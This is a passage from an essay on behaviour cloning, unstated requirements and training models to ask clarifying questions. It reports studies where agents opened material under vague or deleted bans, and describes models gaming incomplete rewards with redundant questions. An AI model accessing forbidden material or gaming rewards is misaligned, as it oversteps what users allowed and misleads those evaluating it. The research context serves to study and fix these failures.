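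Li and colleagues took the most care to make their questions fair. They began with 141 candidates and used 100. They dropped one about a passport appointment at a post office because the rule behind it isn't common knowledge, and their raters chose to walk however the question was worded. They dropped another because its requirement was wrong, or at least disputable, since household bleach can be used in a swimming pool. The remaining questions test what most people would infer. But Li and colleagues also dropped some medical questions with disputable answers, so the results are little evidence of how models handle professional judgment like the pharmacist's.

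They also found that a scorer that is told the hidden requirement can misapply it. When they gave GPT-5.4 the requirement and asked it to mark answers to questions where the requirement no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. Without the requirement, it marked all of them correctly.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, two reviewers had to agree that most people would share each requirement. The AirPods scenario shows how hard that is to judge. The audio balance is shifted to the right, and the agent is supposed to centre it, but a user with weaker hearing in one ear might have moved it on purpose. The scoring doesn't require the agent to restore the setting afterwards, although Sirdeshmukh and Wetter criticise agents in other scenarios for failing to restore a user's settings. A considerate friend would ask before changing the balance, but the agents weren't allowed to ask because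 the test was meant to represent assistants that work in the background.

The table sorts some of the omissions in the three benchmarks by what it would take to discover them.

| Unstated requirement | How an agent could discover it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Something, such as the car, has to be at the destination | Everyday knowledge | Ten models chose correctly 73% of the time |
| Captions belong on the device that is playing the sound | One check | Agents missed it in 73% of scenarios of this type |
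| Documents awaiting legal review shouldn't be archived | One check | 68% of agents didn't check |
| A vaguely worded ban covers certain material | Caution, or a question to the user | Agents complied in 46.6% of runs |
| A deleted ban covers certain material | In most cases, probably only a question to the user | Agents complied in 4.7% of runs |

The rows come from different tests with different models, so the percentages can't be compared closely. But in the first three rows, the models often missed requirements that a sensible person could have met without asking the user. That is the best evidence in these studies that the failures come from the systems themselves. The last row mostly shows that agents don't ask, and it's unclear how many people would have asked.

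### Are demonstrations to blame?

None of the three studies varied the models' training, so a failure in the finished system could come from imitation, reinforcement learning or any other stage. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found that GPT-5 passed 44.9% of their scenarios, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed only 20.5% and 33.7%. They suggest from this that what a model's training emphasizes matters more than its general ability, which is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

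Some of the results fit the argument about copying experts. An employee who knows which folders are off limits doesn't ask about them, so a model trained on records of her work would learn not to ask either. Copying may therefore explain why agents seldom ask about constraints. It doesn't explain why they open forbidden material so readily, because the same records would show the employee leaving those folders alone. Reinforcement learning could explain both behaviors. If the reward depends only on finished work, the agent isn't penalized for opening an extra file, and it may lose the reward if it stops to ask.

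On the paired questions, the ten models also applied requirements that weren't there more often than they overlooked real ones. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument, in which an expert's silence about a requirement teaches a model to overlook it. The models may have learned to be cautious at a later stage of training, or to suspect a trick in questions of this form. For the car wash question, ordinary text offers another explanation. People who write about going 50 metres usually walk, and they rarely need to mention that a car must be present to be washed (an instance of reporting bias).

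How often an agent asks questions also depends on the software around it. When instructions were incomplete, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked the user a question in 47.3% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 3.0% of runs in another called OpenClaw. The model had evidently learned how to ask, and its training can't explain the difference because the same model ran in both harnesses.

Researchers could test the argument directly by training one copy of a model on the work of employees who know the access rules by heart, and another on the work of newcomers who have to look the rules up or ask. If both copies then attempted the same tasks in the same harness, any difference in how often they asked about the rules or broke them would have to come from the demonstrations.

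## Can demonstrations be collected so that they show what experts leave out?

An employee who has to look up the access rules leaves a record of doing so, while one who knows them by heart doesn't. The contents of a demonstration therefore depend on what its author already knows, which a developer has some control over. The pharmacy company could give its model whatever is on the pharmacist's screen, or cover the screen so that she has to ask for the information. It could also have her explain her reasons, or have another model infer what she was probably thinking.

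### Giving the learner what the expert had

If the missing information is a single database field, the company can supply it. If every transcript includes the allergy entry, and the model's input later includes it too, the clone can do what the pharmacist did, at a cost of 0 per visit.

Supplying the entry also helps the clone learn from the questions the pharmacist asks about blank records. Without the entry, the clone asked customers at random, but a clone that can see which records are blank can learn to ask exactly when a record is blank. In an online pharmacy where every record is blank, it would ask everyone.

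In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, Gao objects that somebody will forget something. Suppose the company supplies the allergy entry but overlooks the next tab, which lists the customer's other medicines. Of the customers who aren't allergic, one in fifty takes something that makes drug A dangerous, and the pharmacist gives them drug B. The clone can't see that tab, so it has to guess which customers these are. If a drug interaction does as much harm as an allergic reaction, the average loss from guessing is about 1.85 per visit, compared with 0.9 from asking every non-allergic customer what else they take. The clone now handles allergies perfectly, so the company has less reason to suspect that anything is missing.

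Another pharmacist who saw only the request and the allergy entry would immediately want to know what else the customer was taking. A developer can check for missing information in the same way, by showing an expert only what the model receives and noting what the expert asks for. The original transcripts lack these questions, so the developer might as well record them as demonstrations.

### Hiding things from the expert

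Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, recorded experts who couldn't see everything they needed. In one test, people guided a mouse through computer-generated mazes to a piece of cheese. Ordinary experts saw the whole maze from above and could take the shortest route. "Blindfolded" experts saw only the area right around the mouse, so they had to explore, and they took an average of 51.6 steps, compared with 28.6 for ordinary experts.

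The researchers trained the same kind of network on each set of demonstrations, using 200 mazes, and then tested both clones in new mazes. Both did almost perfectly in their training mazes. In new mazes, the clone of the blindfolded experts kept improving as training went on, while the ordinary clone's score fell slightly. The blindfolded experts' demonstrations were longer, which gave their clone more steps to learn from. To control for this, the researchers ran a smaller comparison in which they matched the total number of steps by giving the ordinary clone more than twice as many demonstrations. The ordinary clone still did much better in its training mazes than in new ones.

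In the other test, people steered a robot arm to push a peg into a matching hole, watching through two cameras on the robot's wrist. For the blindfolded experts, software masked the hole in the images, so they had to try different positions and angles until the peg went in. The researchers also ran a version that added random noise to the whole image instead of masking the hole. The table gives success rates for clones trained on a square and a star, then tested on both of those shapes and two new ones.

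| What the expert saw | Expert's own success (%) | Square (%) | Star (%) | Plus, new (%) | Ellipse, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 71 | 67 | 20 | 17 |
| Mild noise | 96 | 100 | 88 | 96 | 79 |
| Moderate noise | 95 | 92 | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| Heavy noise | 58 | 46 | 38 | 21 | 54 |
| Hole masked | 100 | 96 | 96 | 100 | 96 |

An expert who can see a star-shaped hole lines the peg up with it, so the clone learns movements that suit star-shaped holes, whereas an expert who can't see the hole has to search in a way that would work for almost any shape. The mask worked best, but mild noise did nearly as well and didn't require anyone to decide what to hide. With heavy noise, the experts often failed, and their clone did worse on the training shapes than the ordinary clone.

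The improvement is large, even for a test with only 24 attempts per shape. Some of it may come from more data. The masked demonstrations were 1.2 to 2.8 times as long as the ordinary ones, and the comparison with equal numbers of steps was done on the maze.

Zisselman and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the clone's average reward can fall short of the best possible. One term in the bound grows with √(I/m), where m is the number of tasks demonstrated, such as mazes or hole shapes, and I is how much information about the particular task the expert uses to choose actions. Cutting I to a quarter halves this term, and so does demonstrating four times as many tasks. Other terms account for imperfect training, the number of demonstrations per task, and the reward the expert loses by working without the hidden information. That loss can be zero if the reward depends only on success and the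 blindfolded expert still succeeds, even if more slowly.

The proof assumes a finite set of actions, so it doesn't strictly apply to the robot arm. It also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy, which the cloned pharmacist can't do without the allergy record. Because the result is an upper bound, it limits how badly a clone of a blindfolded expert can do, but it doesn't guarantee that a clone of an ordinary expert will do worse.

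Only the experts were blindfolded, and the recordings kept the full view of the maze and the unmasked hole. The clones could see both in training and in the tests, so they had more information than the people they copied, whereas the cloned pharmacist has less. The study is good evidence that searching carries over to new tasks better than going straight to the goal, but it doesn't test whether blindfolding the expert helps a learner that sees less than an ordinary expert. The closest evidence for that case is the small maze test by Grislain and colleagues, in which a clone with a narrow view learned to search as long as the expert's view was equally narrow.

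For the pharmacy, the company can match the two views by seating the pharmacist at the same chat window that the model will use. This has a big practical advantage over supplying the missing context, which would require the company to list everything she relies on. She should be a stand-in from another town, because the regular pharmacist remembers her customers. If she can't see a customer's record, she will ask about allergies and other medicines, even if nobody at the company thought of either.

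Hiding information from experts makes their demonstrations longer, and a clone may copy questions it doesn't need. If the company later connected the model to the allergy records, the model would still ask everyone about allergies, for a penalty of 1 per visit instead of 0. Zisselman and colleagues also note that each kind of task may require hiding different information. If too little is hidden, the expert won't explore, and if too much is hidden, the expert will act almost at random.

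### Recording the expert's reasons

The pharmacist could instead keep the record in view and say when she is using it. In the 1980s and 1990s, the builders of expert systems developed several ways to get experts to state their reasons. *BC Protocol* (2026) reviews these as background to its own method of collecting training data for language models. They include structured interviews; thinking aloud, as in the studies of surgeons; and the critical decision method, in which an interviewer questions the expert afterwards to reconstruct a decision made under pressure. *Expert Mind* (2026), a system for preserving the knowledge of energy-industry experts, combines thinking aloud with structured interviews.

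Reasoning is easier to record when the expert is a program, because every step can be saved. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) trained learners to reproduce a program's intermediate steps before choosing an action. One of the expert programs solved mazes by searching outwards from its position until it reached the goal, then tracing the route back to find the best first move. The learner received a snapshot of the search at each stage.

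Yang and colleagues report that procedure cloning succeeded 100% of the time in mazes it hadn't trained on. An ordinary clone scored 0% in the larger of these mazes, although it nearly always reached the goal in mazes it had trained on. They also trained a learner to predict the search steps as a side task while choosing its action separately. This helped in the smaller mazes but not in the larger ones, so the learner seems to need to base its choice on the steps.

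Procedure cloning can also help when the expert has information the learner lacks, if the learner can infer it. In another test, two robot arms swept particles into bowls. The expert was a script that had the exact positions of the objects, while the learner had only camera images and the positions of its own arms. The learner first estimated the script's target point, then moved towards it. It got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method.

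A customer's request doesn't contain his allergies in this way. Suppose the pharmacist thinks aloud and says, "There's no allergy on the record, so penicillin is fine." Procedure cloning would train the learner to produce this thought and then act on it. Without the record, the learner would produce the thought for a random nine in ten customers and give them all penicillin. It would make each choice with the same probability as before, and its cost would still be 9.45 per visit.

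But the guess would now be in writing, so the company could have a program block any sale in which the model cites a record it hasn't opened. *Thought Cloning* (2023) tested a similar idea by training agents in a simulated world to copy both thoughts and actions. Checking the agents' thoughts allowed almost all unsafe behaviour to be stopped before it happened. However, the thoughts in the training data were synthetic, and people's spoken thoughts may match their actions less well.

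Recording the expert's reasoning helps most when the transcript already contains everything the expert used. When calculating a child's dose, the pharmacist can write out that 20 kilograms times 15 milligrams per kilogram is 300 milligrams, which gives a learner that is bad at mental arithmetic an example to follow.

The learner has to produce all these steps before it acts, which takes more computation, and someone has to choose which steps to record. Yang and colleagues worked with an expert that played small video games by searching through possible moves. They found the full search too complicated to record, so they kept only the best sequence of moves the expert had found, in reverse order, starting from the goal.

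### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The maze program's recorded steps are the ones that produced its action, but a person's explanation of a decision may not describe how they made it. Yang and colleagues mention asking a human demonstrator to explain a decision, but they didn't try it. MYCIN's physicians often couldn't justify rules they followed, and the surgeons who taught colonoscopy left out many of their decisions even while thinking aloud.

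Still, what people say while deciding contains information that their choices don't. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used language models to find mathematical models of how people choose between risky options. When they included what participants had said while thinking aloud, the resulting models predicted new data significantly better. The structure of the model also changed for 69.4% of participants. If people had made up reasons to suit their choices, we would expect much less improvement. But people's remarks can improve predictions overall even if some of the reasons they give are wrong or incomplete.

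An analyst could test a reason by changing the fact behind it. If the pharmacist says she chose drug B because of the allergy entry, the analyst can show her the same case without the entry and see whether she switches to A. If her choice also changes when the analyst alters something she never mentioned, her explanation was incomplete. Testing each reason takes extra time, and the method works only for facts the analyst thinks to change.

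Projects that collect explanations as training data may not look for this problem. *BC Protocol* aims for reasoning that is natural, complete and dense with information, but a fluent, detailed justification that an expert invented could meet all three standards.

### Letting a model fill in the reasons

A language model can try to reconstruct what experts leave out of their writing when there are too many of them to interview, as on the web. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) treats a finished text as a compressed version of its author's thinking. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini successive passages from web pages and asked for the missing background knowledge and the reasoning behind each claim. One page on a statistical method tells readers to shift the data so that their average is zero. The model added that the method looks for the direction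 in which the data vary most, and that without the shift the average would distort the result.

They then trained TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, on mathematical web pages with these thoughts inserted. The table compares its scores with those of copies trained on other versions of the text. MATH contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains school word problems. Every copy was trained on the same amount of text, 8 billion tokens.

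| Training text | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A small set of web pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| A larger set of web pages, no repeats | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases of the small set | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| The small set with inferred thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

GPT-4o-mini is much better at mathematics than TinyLlama, so some of the improvement probably comes from training on a stronger model's work. But the inferred thoughts raised the MATH score six points more than the paraphrases with added reasoning, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote. When the researchers mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages, the score fell to 22.4%, which suggests that it helps to keep each thought next to the passage it explains.

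Ruan and colleagues also had the small model write thoughts itself, after some initial training on GPT-4o-mini's. For each passage x, it wrote four candidate thoughts and picked one at random, with odds proportional to

w = p(t, x) / q(t | x).

The numerator is the probability that the model gives to the thought t followed by the passage. The denominator is the probability that the model writes t after reading the passage. The weight is higher for thoughts that are simple and make the passage easier to predict, and lower for thoughts that are too obvious. Repeatedly choosing thoughts and training on them improved MATH scores for three rounds. GSM8K scores fell over successive rounds when the model had only a few worked examples, but not when it was first fine-tuned on similar problems.

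A reason the author never had gets the same weight as the author's real reason if it is equally simple and predicts the text equally well.

Later projects have used the same idea on a larger scale. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) told a model to "simulate an expert's in-depth thought process" about each document and added the result to the end of the document. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of this material scored 50.1% on GSM8K and 21.8% on MATH, compared with 19.2% and 9.1% for one trained on the same amount of ordinary text.

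The simulated thoughts were shorter for documents aimed at experts than for those aimed at undergraduates. We might expect the opposite if the model were recovering what writers leave out, because writers can leave out more when their readers are experts. Wang and colleagues suggest that expert documents contain more specialised concepts but don't necessarily take more reasoning steps to understand.

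In *REER-PT*, Que, Shi and colleagues (2026) are more selective. They look for sentences that are hard to predict, have a model explain why each one follows from the text before it, and keep the explanation only if it makes the next part of the text easier to predict. They compared two models with 680 million parameters. The one trained with explanations scored between 0.4 and 2.1 percentage points higher on eleven tests of knowledge and reasoning, but between 1.8 and 2.7 points lower on three tests of programming. Que and colleagues think prose inserted into code taught the model to mix explanations into its programs.

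Their method also skips any sentence that a reader couldn't infer from the text before it, such as one that introduces an arbitrary name or an outside fact. This is sensible if the aim is to teach reasoning. But a customer's allergy is an outside fact, so the method would skip the kind of information the pharmacy transcripts lack.

A plausible but wrong reason can do harm when the true reason is specific to one workplace. A model that has to explain why the small firm's programmers never rename their oddly named database column might write that the name follows an old convention. That explanation would make the code easier to predict, but it leaves out the billing program that depends on the column. A learner trained on it may conclude that the column is safe to rename.

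Thoughts written by a model may also lack the hesitation of real ones. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared recordings of ten students talking through chemistry problems with think-aloud text from GPT-4.1. The model's text was, in the words of the paper's subtitle, "overly coherent, verbose, and confident". If the same is true of simulated experts, a learner trained on their thoughts will have few examples of doubt to copy.

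### The pharmacy transcripts, revised

The table applies each method to two of the pharmacist's sales, the penicillin prescription and the baker's fever medicine. The costs are for the penicillin sale and assume perfect training.

| Change to the transcripts | A typical penicillin sale now contains | Cost per visit | The baker's fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The request and the sale | 9.45 | She sells him paracetamol without asking anything |
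| Add what is on her screen | The request, an entry saying "no known allergy" and the sale | 0, if the model also gets the records | No change, because his travels aren't on the screen |
| Use a stand-in who sees only the chat | The request, a question about allergies, the answer and the sale | 1 | The stand-in doesn't know him, so she is likely to ask whether he has been abroad |
| Have the pharmacist think aloud | The request, "no allergy on the record" and the sale | 9.45, but the guess is visible | She may say that he hasn't been away, if it crosses her mind |
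| Have a model add her thoughts | The request, "she has probably checked for allergies" and the sale | 9.45 | The model may guess that she has ruled out malaria |

A model could improve the transcripts further by adding questions as well as thoughts. It could insert a question about allergies, with the answer "no" if the pharmacist gave penicillin and "yes" if she gave the substitute. A clone trained on these transcripts would ask every customer about allergies, and its cost would fall to 1.

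This method would work even with transcripts from the careless clerk, who picks the drug at random. Many of the invented answers would be false, but the clone would still learn to ask about allergies and choose the right drug for each answer. What it learned about allergies would come from the model that wrote the questions, not from the clerk. The method can therefore supply only questions that the model has already learned a pharmacist should ask.

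The best plan for this company is probably to connect the model to the records wherever it can, and to collect the remaining demonstrations from stand-ins at the chat window who write out their calculations. The company would have to pay the stand-ins for their time. It should also have actors play the customers, at least at first, because a stand-in who can't see the records could miss something dangerous.

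Even then, the transcripts would have gaps. When a customer says his daughter starts nursery on Monday, any local stand-in will know roughly how old she is and won't ask. The company could hire a pharmacist from a country where children start at a different age, but it would first have to realise that a model might not know the local age.

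## Can reward teach a system to look or ask?

A stand-in at the chat window who can't see the record will ask about allergies, but she won't ask about anything she takes for granted. Reward could teach a system to ask those questions too, because nobody has to demonstrate them. The system only has to try them in practice conversations and get better results. Unlike a model trained to say "I don't know", a model that asks can then give the right answer.

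### When a question is worth asking

A system should ask a question when the expected loss it avoids is greater than the cost of asking. Let L(a,z) be the loss from action a when the hidden fact is z, and let c be the cost of the question. If the user answers truthfully, asking pays when

min E[L(a,z)] − E[min L(a,z)] > c,

where both minimums are over the possible actions. The first term is the expected loss from the best single action without asking. The second is the expected loss when the system learns z and then chooses. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, credit Tim Paek and Eric Horvitz with treating conversation as this kind of decision as early as 2000.

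In the pharmacy example, where one customer in ten is allergic, asking raises the expected reward as long as the penalty for a question is less than 4.5. In general, if a share p of customers is allergic, knowing the answer raises the expected reward by the smaller of 100p and 5(1 − p), before subtracting the penalty. With a penalty of 1, asking is better whenever p is between 1% and 80%. Below that range the system should give A without asking, and above it B.

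The system can only apply this rule using its own estimate of p. If it estimates that 0.1% of customers are allergic, it expects to lose only 0.1 per visit by always giving drug A. That is less than the 1 it would lose by asking, so it doesn't ask. If 10% are actually allergic, it loses 10 per visit, slightly more than the clone that guesses. It has applied the rule correctly but gets no sign that its estimate is wrong.

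Reward from real outcomes can correct a wrong prediction about allergies, because allergic reactions lower the score whatever the system predicted. But most systems practise on simulated users, so their reward depends on what the simulator's designers included. If no simulated customer with a fever has ever been to Ghana, asking about travel only lowers the reward, and training discourages it.

### Copying only where the learner could have known

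ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues tested on Poisoned Doors, copies the expert where the learner could have predicted his choice and relies on reward elsewhere. To tell the two apart, it trains an auxiliary network that does nothing but copy the expert from what the learner can observe. The training loss at each step is

w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reward loss),

where the weight w is close to 1 if the auxiliary network reproduces the expert's choice and falls towards 0 as the two diverge.

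Suppose the imitation weight is w = e^(−αd), where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's choice and the auxiliary network's prediction. If the expert always picks a single action, w is the probability the network gave that action, raised to the power α. With three identical unlocked doors, the network can give the expert's door a probability of only a third. If α is 4, imitation then gets a weight of about 1%, and the learner trains almost entirely on reward. In the corridor example, the network can predict the expert perfectly once the goal comes into view, so from there the learner copies the expert.

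Weihs and colleagues tested ADVISOR on thirteen tasks, from Poisoned Doors to realistic 3D simulations of homes. It earned the maximum score on Poisoned Doors. They report that it outperformed imitation, reinforcement learning, and methods that combined the two, either in sequence or at the same time.

They also argue that imitating first and then training with reward can be worse than never imitating. In Poisoned Doors, the agent has to unlearn its habit of opening unlocked doors before it can find the code for the locked one by chance. Developers usually train chat models in this order too, but a chat model has an advantage over the agent because it has already learned from other text how to ask a question.

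The pharmacy would be a harder case for ADVISOR than the doors. An auxiliary network without the allergy record gives drug A a probability of 90%, so the pharmacist looks predictable in the nine visits out of ten when she sells A. With α at 4, imitation would get a weight of 66% in those visits and 0.01% in the rest. The method would therefore still mostly copy the penicillin sales, which ought to begin with a question. Weihs and colleagues mention an alternative that would avoid this, which is to measure the gap as the largest divergence among all situations that look the same to the learner. Both drugs would then count as unpredictable, and reward would decide every visit.

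ADVISOR needs a reward signal and an expert whose choices are available throughout training. Vuorio and colleagues' 2024 Bayesian method infers rewards from demonstrations and the designers' estimate of the penalty for exploring, so it doesn't need to observe them. In their experiments, the agent explored when the expert had known more than it did, and otherwise learned to act optimally from the demonstrations.

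But an expert who always makes the best choice reveals little about how much better it was than the alternatives. Vuorio and colleagues show that arbitrarily small differences in reward would explain his behaviour. The pharmacist would avoid giving penicillin to allergic customers whether the penalty for a reaction was 2 or 100, but asking every customer about allergies, at a penalty of 1 each time, is worthwhile only if the penalty for a reaction is more than 10. Vuorio and colleagues therefore fix the range of possible rewards in advance, so the designers have to specify how much the outcomes matter as well as the penalty for exploring.

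### Chat models ask, but seldom about what is missing

Khebour and Krishnaswamy cite a 2024 comparison by Omar Shaikh and colleagues, which found that language models do less than people to establish that both sides understand each other, and tend to assume that they do. They suggest that the way developers collect ratings may be one reason. A rater who judges a single reply can't give a question credit for the better answer it leads to a turn later. If so, the problem comes partly from training on ratings, not only from copying experts.

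One test uses conversations about items in a shop. A customer might ask how highly rated "that one" is when the phrase could refer to any of seven items. The model receives a list of the candidates with their brands, prices, sizes and positions. It can ask about up to three of these features before choosing an item. The reward is 1 for a correct choice and -1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question asked.

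With no special instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked a question in 52% of the conversations that had only one candidate item and in 26% of those that had several. It scored an average of 0.486 per conversation, lower than the 0.584 it scored when told to answer immediately. Most of its questions were routine for a shop assistant, such as whether the customer needed anything else. In a separate set of 960 conversations, 343 of which were ambiguous, only six of its opening replies asked which item the customer meant. This suggests that counting question marks is a poor way to measure whether a model seeks missing information, though Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and current models may well do better.

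### Five comparisons of imitation and reward

Khebour and Krishnaswamy then trained the same model to ask, and four other studies did something similar.

- Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a model to question the author of an incomplete software bug report before a separate coding agent started work.
- Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a system called CIGAsk, mainly on questions about company accounts, some of which leave out the year or another detail.
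- Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, used conversations about booking restaurants, hotels and trains.
- Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, trained models to write the questions that a reviewer might ask about a scientific paper.

The table gives results for Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

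| Study | Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khebour and Krishnaswamy | Average reward (maximum 1) | 0.486 | 0.938 | 0.918 to 0.940 |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Bugs fixed (%) | 22.4, with no questions | 24.2 | 36.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Overlap with the right answer (maximum 1) | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.795 |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | Bookings completed (%) | 25.6 | 28.8 | 46.2 |
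| Sharma and colleagues | Quality of the question (maximum 3) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Imitation did as well as reward only in the shop. The demonstrator there was a program that had the right answer but asked questions as if it didn't, choosing the feature that best narrowed down the remaining candidates. It was in effect a blindfolded expert, so its demonstrations contained the questions the learner needed. The clone asked in every ambiguous conversation and in none of the others. Just 150 real conversations were nearly enough to teach it when to ask, but with so few it usually chose the wrong item when it needed two or more questions. The task also made it unusually easy to tell when not to ask, because there is nothing to ask when the list has only one candidate.

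Khebour and Krishnaswamy tried three reward-based training methods, and two made the clone slightly worse. In one of the five runs with GRPO, a common method, the model mostly stopped asking second questions. On another set of conversations, the averages imply that one run never asked anything. The third method, BACE, matched imitation. It left the clone unchanged to write questions and answers, and trained only a small component to choose between them. Over 99% of that component's decisions followed the single rule of asking while more than one candidate remained.

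Khebour and Krishnaswamy argue that imitation still has a basic weakness, because it doesn't respond to the penalty for asking a question. Its training loss treats a needless question and a wrong answer alike, as departures from the demonstration. They kept the penalty at 0.1 throughout, so they didn't test this, but simple arithmetic supports their argument. With two candidates left, a guess earns 0 on average and a decisive question earns 1 minus the penalty, so asking stops being worthwhile when the penalty passes 1. A model trained to copy the old demonstrations would keep asking whatever the penalty. Changing its behaviour would require new demonstrations, while a developer using reward could change the penalty and retrain.

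### Why imitation did worse elsewhere

The software model also learned from demonstrations that contained questions. Another language model had removed details from 3,000 bug reports and written questions asking for them. After this training, the software model often asked for details already in the report, or used stock questions that would fit almost any bug. There is no short list of features to ask about in a bug report, so copying the form of a good question is much easier than working out which question a particular report needs.

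CIGAsk's starting model was trained to copy about 1,300 conversations, including some with clarifying questions, but it never asked anything in the tests, even when the user's request had two possible meanings. Its answers did improve, because it had learned more about the task.

Sharma and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on some 13,000 questions that reviewers had asked about machine-learning papers. The model learned the reviewers' phrasing and tone but scored only 0.03 out of 3 for effort, use of evidence, and grounding in the paper. A good reviewer's question depends on knowledge of the field and on a suspicion formed while reading, and the training data contains neither. The model may have learned to produce an average reviewer's question, which would sound right for almost any paper.

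Acikgoz and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of conversations with the same goal. In one, the assistant asked a question and succeeded, and in the other it didn't ask and failed. The method, called direct preference optimisation, makes the first kind of conversation more probable relative to the second. It reached 45.7%, almost the same as the 46.2% from reinforcement learning. So plain imitation may have lacked examples of what goes wrong without the question, and a fixed dataset can supply those if somebody knows which questions to leave out.

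### What the reward has to include

Rewarding only a correct final result did little to make CIGAsk ask the user questions. Li and colleagues added two other rewards. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the right answer. The other adds 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 if it fails to ask about one or asks about a clear request. The table shows what each reward contributed.

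| Reward | Asked when ambiguous (%) | Asked when clear (%) | Overlap with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 8.7 | 3.5 | 0.683 |
| Right answer and useful reply | 17.1 | 3.6 | 0.736 |
| Right answer and ambiguity bonus | 76.3 | 16.7 | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3 | 26.0 | 0.795 |

Most of the increase in asking came from the ambiguity bonus, which relies on people having already labelled each request as clear or ambiguous. The reward therefore taught the model to recognise omissions that somebody had noticed. This helps when a question about accounts leaves out the year. It wouldn't help with the billing program that reads an oddly named database column, because a labeller would probably have marked requests to rename the column as clear.

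These figures come from one training run for each version, so small differences between them may be due to chance. The usefulness reward also depended on having the unchanging copy score the questions. When the model in training scored its own questions instead, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests, and its answers were little better than after imitation.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues rewarded four properties of the model's questions rather than correct results. A question should not ask for something already in the report, should not be a stock question, should have an answer in the full report, and should concern the kind of information that most helps the coding agent. To reward correct results, they would have had to run the agent for up to 30 steps on every set of questions the model proposed.

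The trained model asked an average of 3.0 questions per bug, and the agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs. When GPT-5 asked the questions, the average was 5.1 and the agent fixed 35.6%. With the full reports, the agent fixed 41.6%. The difference between the two questioners is only about three fixes out of 250 bugs, but asking fewer questions helps the person who has to answer them.

Their evidence about which information helps most is weaker than they suggest. They write that people most often omit the expected behaviour, but that information about the error is the most useful. In their table, however, error information is missing from 65% of the incomplete reports and expected behaviour from 33%, while their text reverses these figures. If the table is right, the detail people most often omit is also the most useful.

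### Needless questions and gamed rewards

A reward for asking can easily produce too many questions. About 16% of the requests in CIGAsk's main dataset are ambiguous. If the test had the same mix, roughly three in five of the model's questions were about requests that were already clear. So many unnecessary questions may be acceptable if a wrong answer does serious harm, but users who have to confirm the obvious several times a day will start to skip them. On two sets of general-knowledge questions that it hadn't trained on, CIGAsk produced clarifying questions less often, in 6% and 9% of cases.

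Acikgoz and colleagues did not penalize needless questions, and they acknowledge that a model might exploit this by asking long or repetitive ones. In their tests, however, conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. They trained and tested on the same part of the dataset. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations, scored the questions and played the users, so the trained model may partly have learned behavior that works specifically with Claude.

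Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe how their model would exploit an incomplete reward. Without the rule against redundant questions, it could read that a build had failed with exit code 1 and then ask what the exit code was. Such a question always has an answer, so it scores well on answerability. Without the rule against stock questions, the model would ask about software versions in every case. When the researchers removed the requirement that the full report contain the answer, the share of bugs fixed fell to 24.4%, barely above the share fixed with no questions.

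Each of these rules blocks a trick the researchers had identified. Even with all the rules in place, only about 37% of the model's questions had an answer in the full report.

The way Sharma and colleagues measured IntelliAsk's improvement has a related problem. The score of 0.17 comes from the same reward model that was used to train it. That reward model agreed with human experts on 72% of individual judgements, which leaves plenty of room for poor questions to score well. Experts who didn't know the source of each question gave a larger version of IntelliAsk, with 32 billion parameters, 0.66 out of 3, compared with 0.80 for OpenAI's o3 and 1.57 for human reviewers. They didn't rate the larger version's base model, so their scores can't show how much the training helped.

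### Rare dangers

Pharmacists and doctors ask many routine questions whose answer is nearly always no. These questions are worth asking because a yes matters so much, but they are difficult to learn from reward. If one in a thousand customers with a fever has malaria, there is about a 61% chance that 500 practice conversations with such customers will include no malaria cases.

GRPO, which all five studies used for at least one model, can make this worse. The model attempts the same request several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. In its usual form, it then divides by the group's standard deviation, which puts every group on the same scale and removes any difference in stakes between them.

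Suppose a pharmacy model makes four attempts with each practice customer, asking about allergies in two and selling drug A without asking in the other two. If the customer isn't allergic, asking scores −1 and not asking scores 0. Subtracting the mean of the four scores and dividing by their standard deviation turns these into −1 and +1. If the customer is allergic, the scores are −1 and −100, which become +1 and −1. A possibly fatal sale therefore influences training no more than an unnecessary question does. If nine in ten customers aren't allergic, training would push the model to stop asking, even though asking scores an average of 9 points higher per visit than always selling A.

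The five studies wouldn't have exposed this problem, because none tested rare errors that were far more serious than the rest. A developer could avoid it by leaving out the division, so that a score of −100 isn't scaled down.

### The pull of the imitated model

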